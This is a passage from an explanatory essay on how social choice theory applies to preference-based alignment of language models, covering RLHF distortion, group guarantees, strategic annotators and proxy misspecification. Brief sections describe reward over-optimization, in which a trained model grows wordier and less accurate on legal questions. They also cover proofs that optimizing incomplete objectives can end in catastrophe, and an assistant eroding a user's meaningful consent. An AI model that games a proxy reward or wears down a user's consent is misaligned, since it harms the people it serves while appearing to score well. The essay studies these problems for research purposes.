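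With the original 100 people, the lottery picks the Condorcet winner, so the assistant would always give a plain verdict, whether or not refusal was an option. The 40 people who rank P last would always get it, as they do under Copeland's rule.

Exact duplicates of an answer don't affect the lottery's treatment of the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the probabilities no matter how similar they are. Suppose we add A′, a light rewording of A that everyone ranks right next to A. If 51% of people prefer A′, it takes A's entire 50% share and A drops to zero. Few users would mind, but a developer who inspects the probabilities of individual answers could easily misread them.

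### How much welfare comparisons can hide

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so a rule that relies on them may choose an answer with low average utility. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, across all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that average utility could be as low as a fifth of what was achievable.

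Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated distortion for the main alignment methods. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the developer has unlimited comparisons for a single prompt, and that each person follows her own Bradley–Terry model. She prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\eta$ measures how sharply her choices track her utilities and is the same for everyone. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

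$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when $\eta$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. For large $\eta$ it is roughly $\eta/2$.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer is best. In one example with $\eta = 5$, about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other answer. The first group chooses A over another answer 99% of the time and the second does so 38% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits 50–50, because nobody prefers either answer. People therefore appear indifferent among all the answers, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If there are many answers, any rule based on these comparisons will usually miss A.

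The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Someone who picks the better answer only 55% of the time cares very little which one she gets, but someone who always picks it could care a little or a lot.

Nash learning achieves the best possible bound, and standard RLHF does not. These are the results for large $\eta$:

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the reference policy |
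|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| Standard RLHF | At least about $\eta$, at most a multiple of $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. Suppose $\eta$ is 10 and nearly everyone gets 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because its few supporters prefer it to C. If nearly every comparison involves C, B gets a higher fitted score than A. Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces C, so training can effectively only shift probability between A and B. RLHF then chooses B, even though its average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

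That example is contrived, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. Distortion is also measured on the worst population that fits the assumptions, which may be very different from a system's actual users. The result is a good reason to prefer Nash learning if a developer knows little about those users and wants to maximize average utility, but it doesn't cover how that utility is distributed.

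### Guarantees for groups

A policy that serves the average person well can still serve a minority badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound for Nash learning to every group on a list that the developer writes in advance. The method uses one comparison from each person and that person's group memberships, which the developer might infer from account settings or custom instructions. It learns a single policy that can answer members of different groups differently.

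The method guarantees that no fixed lottery over answers would be much more popular with a group's members than the policy they get, and this holds for all groups at once. Each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group, is therefore within the bound above.

If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one. But ten overlapping groups can create over a thousand combinations of memberships, with very little data for most of them. Brodkey and colleagues avoid splitting the data, so the number of comparisons they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

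A group whose members agree can have much lower distortion than the bound. If almost everyone in the group has the same favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the groups separated the 60 from the 40, the assistant would learn to give plain verdicts to the 60 and hedged answers to the 40.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with held-out ratings. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable test because nobody minds what other people drink. The method counts only the utility that people get from their own answers, so it ignores the fact that some of the 40 mind what the assistant tells the 60. It also can't help a minority that the developer left off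 the list.

### What a second comparison reveals

Answer A was hidden in this population only because each person made just one comparison. Suppose instead that each person compares A with two different answers, and that her two choices are independent given her utilities. The 20% who love A choose it in both comparisons with probability 99%, and the other 80% do so with probability 14%. Overall, A wins both comparisons for 31% of people. Any other answer, tested the same way with A left out, wins both for only 25%. Paired comparisons show whether the same people keep choosing A, which can't be learned from the average win rate that single comparisons give.

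The same information lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average. If P and H split people 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or half may love P and hate H while the other half feel the opposite. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild conditions on how answers and preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer can then optimize any welfare measure that depends on those types. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can have a similar effect, and how long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

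The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, which is unnecessary with anonymous pooling. The method also depends on a model of why people are inconsistent. If someone changes her answer because she is tired, or repeats it because she remembers her last one, the developer will misjudge how much she cares.

### Average welfare, Nash welfare and maximin

A developer who has comparable utilities can combine them in several ways. The average counts equal gains equally, whoever receives them. *Nash welfare* multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so it favours answers that leave nobody with very little. For example, two people who get 2 each have a Nash welfare of 4, while two people who get 3 and 1 have a Nash welfare of 3, although the average is 2 in both cases. *Maximin* selects the answer that gives its worst-off person the highest utility.

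The three can disagree about the death penalty question. Suppose everyone gets 1 from their favourite answer, and the 60 get 0.4 from a hedge and nothing from a refusal. The best default then depends on how much the 40 get from a plain verdict:

| Utility of P to each of the 40 | Highest average | Highest Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | P | P | H |
| 0.2 | P | H | H |
| 0.05 | H | H | H |

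A practical advantage of Nash welfare over the average is that multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the winner, because it multiplies every answer's Nash welfare by the same factor. But the winner does depend on where each person's zero is. Bargaining theory sets it at the utility she would get without an agreement.

Maximin gives great influence to whoever does worst. If a 101st person got 0.2 from P and 0.1 from H, she alone would change the maximin choice from H to P in the first two rows. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al.) applies maximin to groups, to make the policy as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Using groups limits the influence of one unusual person, but the result depends on how the developer forms them.

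A similar choice arises when a developer decides whose feedback to collect. Developers often save money by having a language model predict people's preferences from their profiles, but the predictions are worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, divide a limited number of human labels by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

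where $U_i$ measures how accurately the training data represent person $i$, $w_i$ is her weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. At $\rho = 1$ this is a weighted average. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it behaves like Nash welfare, and very negative values give maximin.

In one experiment with synthetic personas, Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to a chosen group and to personas that the data represented badly. Using the personas' own labels for only 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between a model trained entirely on predicted labels and one trained entirely on the personas' own. The result shows that the method can find a simulator's errors, but human preferences may be harder to predict and less stable than those of the personas.

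### Limiting harm, tested on four datasets

A developer who finds maximin too strict can maximize average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The method needs a separate list of weights $\theta_n$ for each person $n$. It describes a system by its *impact* $\psi$, which lists how much more of each feature the system's choices deliver than a coin toss between the available options would. Person $n$'s welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by her weight for that feature, and the developer solves

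$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n^{\top}\psi \ge b \;\text{ for every } n$$

With a minimum $b$ of zero, nobody does worse than they would under a coin toss. Raising $b$ as far as possible gives maximin. The solution also maximizes a weighted average that gives more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

The researchers tested this on four sets of real people's choices about who should receive a kidney, which organization should receive donated food, which language model answer is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, then calculated how people would fare under four methods: maximizing average welfare, standard RLHF, following a randomly chosen person, and maximizing average welfare with a minimum.

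For the language-model answers, which came from 2,387 people, each of the first three methods left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it further. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people, and removing one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else.

Following a random person can have unlimited distortion in theory. It does very badly when a small group cares enormously about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, as in the Pell Grant example. But it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four datasets, because none of them had that structure. People's preferences about kidneys and food mostly differed in strength, while their preferences about trolley problems and language-model answers were often opposed. The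 method also spread welfare more evenly than the others under the assumption that people's choices were nearly deterministic. A single model can match these results on average by varying its answers, except in limiting cases that it can only approach.

These are calculations from fitted preferences, not measurements of how people fared with a trained assistant. The measure of welfare is also debatable, because Bradley–Terry weights reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they have at stake. If the fitted weights describe someone inaccurately, setting a minimum for everyone may not protect that person.

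### Several reward models instead of one

All the methods so far produce one policy, even if it treats groups differently. Developers can also train several reward models, each representing a different point of view. They usually group annotators by demographics or by similar choices and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that needs no groups. It fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer.

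Two models would be enough to reproduce the original 100 people's split on every pair of answers. One ranks the answers P, H, R, with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them H, R, P, with a weight of 40%.

How many models a population needs, and which views they should represent, is a problem of proportional representation. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, consider how to replace $n$ people's rankings with $k$ rankings that represent them fairly. With 100 people and five output rankings, each output ranking stands for 20 people. The paper compares three definitions of fairness:

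- *Positional proportionality*: if at least 40 people place an answer in their top two, at least two of the five rankings must do so as well. The same applies to other positions and numbers of people.
- *Solid coalitions*: if at least 40 people have the same set of answers at the top, in any order, at least two of the five rankings must have that set at the top.
- *Pairwise proportionality*: if at least 40 people prefer one answer to another, at least two of the five rankings must agree.

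A developer can always satisfy either of the first two definitions, and the paper gives fast algorithms for doing so. The third, which is closest to the comparisons that RLHF collects, is sometimes impossible to satisfy. If preferences are single-peaked, it can always be satisfied, and one set of rankings can satisfy all three definitions. Some of the output rankings may have to be ones that nobody holds. If they must all come from real people, it is sometimes impossible to satisfy any of the three definitions.

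Fair representation among the models doesn't guarantee fair representation in the assistant's answers. Three of the five rankings would be P, H, R and two would be H, R, P. If the five models take a majority vote on each question, P wins every time and the 40 are no better off. Choosing one model at random gives the same result as following a randomly chosen person. The assistant could show both answers, but on this question that might look a lot like a hedge.

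The last possibility is to match each user with the model that suits her. Full personalization goes further and learns a reward function for every user. Few people provide enough comparisons for that, so researchers usually learn a small set of components from all users' data and estimate only how much each component matters to each user. Personalization may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit how far it goes.

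### People who label strategically

Annotators may misreport their preferences to influence the result, as 21 of the 60 could under Borda's rule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same weakness in two methods designed for people with different preferences, MaxMin-RLHF and one that maximizes a cautious estimate of total welfare.

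The example for the second method has two annotators. We can suppose one values only candour and the other only restraint. The first answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and the second scores 0.75 on candour and 0 on restraint. If both annotators are honest, the first answer wins because its total welfare is 1, compared with 0.75 for the second. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike restraint as much as she likes candour. Her pretended dislike cancels the other annotator's preference, so the second answer wins. Her own utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can destroy nearly all the achievable welfare.

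Preventing this completely can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never gives any of $k$ annotators a reason to lie, in some cases it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best total welfare, or 1% with 100 annotators. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options, and either approach can be terrible for everyone else.

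One proposed method leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate list of weights to each annotator's comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. If five annotators' weights on candour are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the annotator at 0.9 can claim a weight of 100 without moving the median from 0.5. An annotator can gain less by lying as she makes more comparisons, provided they cover the relevant kinds of answer well.

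This remedy makes demanding assumptions, including that policies can deliver every combination of features within some range, so that a developer could increase candour without reducing restraint. That isn't true of P, H and R. The method also needs a lot of data, because one part of its error grows with the number of annotators. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

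The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. The proof that the method approaches the best total welfare relies on the median weight settling near the average as more annotators join. In the Pell Grant example, the median stays far below the average, so the assistant would still leave the grant out.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more favourable conclusion about standard RLHF. If annotators' choices are deterministic and the system will face the same questions it saw in training, pooling their labels gives nobody a reason to lie. This is consistent with the Borda example because the fitted scores are used differently in the two cases. In the paper's model, the system chooses each of two options about as often as the scores predict people would, so an annotator's vote shifts the probabilities a little in the direction she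 votes. In the Borda example, the developer always uses the top-scoring answer, so a small change in the scores can change every response. The harder a developer optimizes against the reward model, the closer the system comes to the Borda example.

### Changing values before anyone measures them

A method that gives people no reason to lie still uses whatever values they hold when the developer asks. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how someone could influence a system by changing those values or by changing who and what the system counts. He identifies three decisions that determine what "society's values" are, and gives examples of how a designer could abuse each. A designer can give *standing* only to allies, so that nobody else's values count, bias *measurement* by asking loaded questions, or bias *aggregation*, much as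 politicians do when they redraw electoral districts in their own favour.

For the death penalty question, a company could survey only paying subscribers, ask whether people want "a straight answer or an evasive one", or choose which answers people compare. The choice of answers can decide whether P or H wins under Borda's rule.

Outsiders can also interfere once the system is running. In Baum's most extreme case, someone kills everyone who holds a different ethical view, and a system built to follow the values of everyone currently alive then adopts the killer's view. Such a system could give people an incentive to kill, since killing would let them control what it does. Forcing a population to assimilate would similarly change the values the system measures. A strategyproof rule prevents neither, because the survivors can report their values honestly and the rule will still combine them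 faithfully.

Baum defines manipulation broadly and doesn't think all of it is bad. Teaching ethics and publishing arguments about values also change people's values. If the 40 came to accept plain verdicts after a fair public debate, most people would want the assistant to reflect that. They would feel differently if an assistant had spent a year steering the 40 towards that view. The rankings would be the same in both cases, so the designer needs another standard for deciding which changes to respect. Baum argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are.

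## Why no aggregation rule can correct a faulty encoding

Suppose 60 people tick a plain verdict (P), but 15 of them do so only because it came first on the screen. Majority voting then chooses P even though most people prefer a hedge (H). No aggregation rule, however sophisticated, can catch the mistake, because the recorded rankings are the same as those 60 sincere supporters of P would have produced.

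### Different values, identical records

Let $v$ stand for the values of everyone in a population, $E$ for the encoding and $F$ for the aggregation rule, so that the developer ends up with $F(E(v))$. If a second population has different values $v'$ but the same encoding, then

$$E(v) = E(v') \;\Rightarrow\; F(E(v)) = F(E(v'))$$

whatever the rule $F$ is. If the two populations need different actions, the result is wrong for at least one of them. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help, since both populations would get the same probabilities.

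Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build the same limit into a model of a single designer. The designer's true reward function $r^*$ influences the proxy $\hat{r}$ only through a message $M$, such as a set of comparisons:

$$r^* \to M \to \hat{r}$$

A message of $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ sets of preferences. If there are more possible sets than that, some of them must produce the same message, and no later processing can separate them.

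Identical records do no harm when the populations need the same action. The two neighbours who rank P last for different reasons need the same action, at least until the developer makes the assistant more accurate. The argument also does not count against rules that average out random mistakes. If 100 people's recorded utilities are each off by about 0.2 in random directions, their average is off by only about 0.02, though averaging does not remove systematic errors.

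A developer with outside knowledge can also do better. The developer might shuffle the order of the answers for some people, learn that a quarter of the ticks for P come from its position, and move 15 votes to H. Majority voting would then choose correctly, but only because the developer repaired the encoding first.

### Two people and two settings

Suppose two people share an assistant with two settings, X and Y. The developer gives each person a form asking how useful they found the answers to their own questions. The second person also objects to what the assistant tells other people under X, but the form doesn't ask about that.

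| | X, as recorded | Y, as recorded | X, in truth | Y, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the two people | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Average welfare, Nash welfare and maximin can produce different results on the death penalty question. Here all three produce X with the recorded numbers but would produce Y with the true ones. A developer who switches from one rule to another to be fairer to the second person therefore still gives her X.

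According to the record, both people prefer X, so every rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must choose it. Dropping the condition wouldn't help, because a rule that chose Y from this record would also choose Y for two people who really do both prefer X. A rule that always follows the first person would choose X from the true utilities too, so its choice is correct by its own standard. But every rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and would have chosen Y from the true utilities wrongly chooses X here.

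A cautious rule also needs more information. If any recorded utility may be up to 0.4 too high, each stakeholder's worst-case utility is 0.2 for X and 0.1 for Y, so the rule still chooses X. It favours Y only if the developer knows that the utilities for X are the doubtful ones.

Some errors are harmless. If the form had overstated the second person's utility by 0.4 for both settings, X would have been the right choice under all three rules. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant still ranks every output correctly. An error matters when it is larger for some options than for others, especially when it favours the options a system is likely to find.

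### What optimization adds

A developer choosing between two settings can at worst pick the wrong one. A system that searches through millions of possibilities may find some where the error is far larger. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the error is an omission. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

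Their first theorem shows that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and score higher.

Suppose there are 9 units to divide among three goods, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The best division is 3 units each, worth 5.20. Now give a robot an objective that names only the first two goods, and start it from a division that favours the third:

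| Units of each good | Score on the two named goods | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Optimization helps at first because the named goods are scarce. It does harm beyond the even split, and the final state is worse than the starting one even though the score rises at every step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total eventually falls whichever two of these the designers name.

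Aggregation doesn't prevent this if everyone's encoding omits the same thing. If each person's recorded utility depends only on the first two goods, then their sum, product and minimum also depend only on those two. In the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, for example, no way of combining people's answers could have made the scores reflect a patient's dependents.

Consulting more people can help if they leave out different things. Suppose one person's encoding includes the first and second goods and another's includes the second and third. Maximizing the sum of their scores gives the three goods 1.5, 6 and 1.5 units. The true value is 4.90, which is still below 5.20 but well above 4.24. The improvement comes from the second person's information about the third good, which no rule could have obtained from the first person's answers.

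The loss in this example is limited because an amount can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The second condition matters in practice because a robot that ignores the number of flowers in a garden can at worst leave none, whereas one that ignores debt or pollution can do much more damage.

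Marklund and colleagues study very capable systems with fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The catastrophe requires competence, since a robot that acts at random will probably just fall over. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its objective, conditions very different from those of a chatbot that hedges too much. It also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people.

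### Why designers leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares trying to name everything that matters in an objective function to writing a complete contract, which would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Economists consider such contracts routinely impossible. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 is incomplete, because it doesn't rule out rotten peas, which the buyer surely didn't mean to pay for.

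Contracts have gaps because the parties can't think of everything, because drafting is expensive, and because a court can't verify some of the things they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar causes for misspecified rewards in AI. Designers overlook circumstances, run out of time, or care about something that nobody knows how to turn into a training signal. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat misspecified rewards as normal and ask how to design well despite them.

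In contract theory, adding an accurate measure can make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which are easy to measure. This draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, in the three-goods example, a robot with a perfectly accurate measure of only two of the goods would ruin an even split that a robot with no objective would leave alone.

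Human contracts work despite their gaps because other institutions fill them. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She will walk around it, though the contract doesn't mention it, because breaking it could bring legal penalties, disapproval and guilt. A robot given only the same reward would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms outside the objective. They don't mean a fixed list of norms, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

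Modern language models have learned much of this background from text, and most could probably explain why the mover should avoid the vase. But a system that can explain a norm won't necessarily follow it, and training it towards a reward that ignores vases can still teach it to break them. Stańczak and colleagues see the gaps as an opportunity for the people affected to help decide what a system should do.

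### Reward models under pressure

A learned reward can go wrong by responding to an irrelevant feature, as well as by omission. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is still mostly accurate. Before training, a model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The true acceptabilities of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to the irrelevant feature.

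Suppose only the bad answer has this feature, at a strength of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one first. With the RLHF formula from earlier, in which a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization, the results are:

| Training | How often the model gives the bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
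| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimization helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. A developer who tested the reward only on typical outputs and under moderate optimization would have little reason to worry.

Researchers call the harmful stage *over-optimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023. In one of their methods, a model produces $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the curve they fitted to the true reward in this form:

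$$R = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K$$

where $K$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. The square root dominates at first, so quality rises. It peaks when $\sqrt{K} = d_1/(2d_2)$ and then falls. The coefficients changed predictably with the size of the reward model, but the researchers found no comparably clean law for the amount of preference data. DPO shows a similar rise and fall, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

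These experiments couldn't measure what people truly valued. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the decline appeared under a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model, so strictly the result concerns the gap between two models.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this limitation by using legal questions with known answers. After training, a model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%.

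*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of methods that select among a model's outputs, in which optimizing a flawed proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. Developers therefore have reason to check for over-optimization, but they can't assume it will appear at a standard point in training.

### Whether anyone can measure the gap

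The legal questions had correct answers to check against, but there is no correct answer to how an assistant should discuss the death penalty. LaCroix argues that without such answers, we cannot measure the gap between an objective and people's values.

The argument concerns objectives, the first of LaCroix's three axes of misalignment (the others are information and principals). He illustrates a faulty objective with software that predicts crime from past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so neighbourhoods with many patrols look dangerous and get even more of them. Giving every neighbourhood an equal vote on how to use the predictions would change whose interests count, but it wouldn't correct the arrest data.

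LaCroix argues that measuring how far an objective is from the true goal requires a formal statement of that goal, and anyone who had one would use it as the objective. Nobody has such a statement for complex social goals, so he concludes that measuring the degree of misalignment for them is "impossible in principle". He accepts that it may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

This argument against a complete measure is convincing, but developers can find parts of the gap without one. A measure that is too slow or expensive to optimize can still be good enough to expose an error. In the example with two settings, a long conversation with the second person would reveal that X is worth much less to her than the form suggested. The developer couldn't hold such a conversation about every output during training, but could hold a few to check the result.

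LaCroix can reply that the conversation is also an encoding. The interviewer chooses the questions, and the second person may say what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. The developer has therefore found a disagreement between two imperfect measures, and has to judge which is closer to the second person's values. That judgment is often easy, as it is here, but no series of such checks can show that nothing is missing. LaCroix concludes that the practical question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks, and that people have to answer it by weighing possible harms under uncertainty.

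### Systems that change the world they serve

Even a perfect encoding could go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed formal statement of human values is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. It argues that facts about what people choose can't establish what a system ought to do, and that some values have no common measure. It also argues that a system used by millions of people changes their world, so the concepts in its specification may no longer fit.

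In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers encode consent by training an assistant to get a user's approval before it takes important steps. Over time the user comes to trust the assistant so much that she approves things she would once have refused. The assistant still has her consent in the sense of explicit approval, but perhaps not in the sense of a free and unmanipulated choice, and the original encoding can't distinguish between the two.

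Something similar could happen to P. When people first rank the answers, a plain verdict may be one of many opinions a user hears. If nearly everyone later relies on the same assistant, P has a different effect on public debate, and a person could reasonably rank it lower without changing her values. The result of applying an aggregation rule to the old rankings would not reflect this change.

Spizzirri calls this conceptual change and distinguishes it from the ordinary kind that new data can fix. In an example from Stańczak and colleagues that looks like the ordinary kind, a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text may treat remote work as unprofessional. The consent example is less clearly a conceptual change. People knew long before AI that a trusted adviser can manipulate someone into agreeing, and the law has rules about it. A better specification could have included this from the start.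 The example may show that the encoding was too narrow, a familiar problem, rather than that the concept changed.

The trap Spizzirri describes also applies only to specifications that no longer update in response to the system they govern, and fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor closely. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another, but leaves open whether someone will find one that works. The claim that the problem grows as systems become more capable is a prediction. Spizzirri proposes instead a system whose values develop continuously through interaction with people, and acknowledges risks such as someone manipulating the process or the values drifting away from human ones.

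### Choosing the rule

So far, the developer has known which aggregation rule to apply. But people who disagree about the answers may also disagree about the rule, and asking them to vote on it can lead to a regress, because that vote also needs a rule.

Suppose the 100 people have to choose among three procedures for the death penalty question: majority voting (which selects P), Borda's rule (which selects H) and a standing policy of refusing (R). If they care only about the result, they will rank the procedures as they ranked the answers. Sixty will put majority voting first, Borda second and refusal last, while forty will put Borda first, refusal second and majority voting last. Majority voting wins if they choose the procedure by majority vote, and Borda's rule wins if they choose it by Borda's rule, so they would still have to agree on a rule for choosing the procedure.

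The choice of rule is therefore a value judgment that people's preferences alone cannot settle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a related conclusion from the work of Arrow and Sen: any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgments about which values to pursue, so it will conflict with some people's values. Spizzirri similarly objects to giving a system "meta-preferences" about how to resolve conflicts between values. People disagree about those as well, so each disagreement requires a further level of preferences, and this either continues forever or ends in a choice that the preferences don't determine.

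People can still have reasons for such a choice. If they don't know which side they will be on in future disputes, they may agree on a rule because it seems fair across all of them, as citizens sometimes accept an election they lost. Real agreement would end the regress in practice, but it would not repair the encoding, because even a rule that everybody accepts would select X for the two people who share the assistant. LaCroix makes the same criticism of fair-process views, on which a system counts as aligned if people accept the procedure behind it.

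### Accepting a limited loss

A developer may not need a perfect encoding. If every option's recorded average utility is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average, choosing the option with the highest recorded average loses at most $2\varepsilon$, because the chosen option may be up to $\varepsilon$ worse than recorded and the best option up to $\varepsilon$ better. That is accurate enough for many tasks. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) suggests that a single score works well when the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable against one another. Writing code to pass a set of tests often comes close to meeting these conditions.

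The guarantee holds only if the error is small for every option the system can reach. Developers usually check the options that come up often, but a strong optimizer searches for exceptions, such as the bad answer that the model originally gave only 2% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the average. Choosing X over Y lowers the two people's true average utility from 0.5 to 0.4, but the first person gains 0.1 while the second loses 0.3, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

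Marklund and colleagues show that restricting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. In the three-goods example, that means stopping at 3 units each. But the robot's own score keeps rising past that point, so a developer needs independent evidence of true value to know when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave every unnamed attribute as it was. If the three goods start at 5, 1 and 3 units, it can equalize the first two and raise the true value from 4.97 to 5.20, and any gain in its score is also a gain in true value. It is difficult to make a robot preserve things nobody has listed. Penalizing all changes to the world is one approach, but a useful robot has to change something.

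### Asking more questions

The identical-encodings argument applies to one encoding, and a developer can collect a better one. One extra question about other people's conversations would have shown whether the second person values X at 0.2 or 0.6. This is often the easiest solution, and it needs no new aggregation rule. But the developer must think of the question, and the person must have a reasonably stable answer to it.

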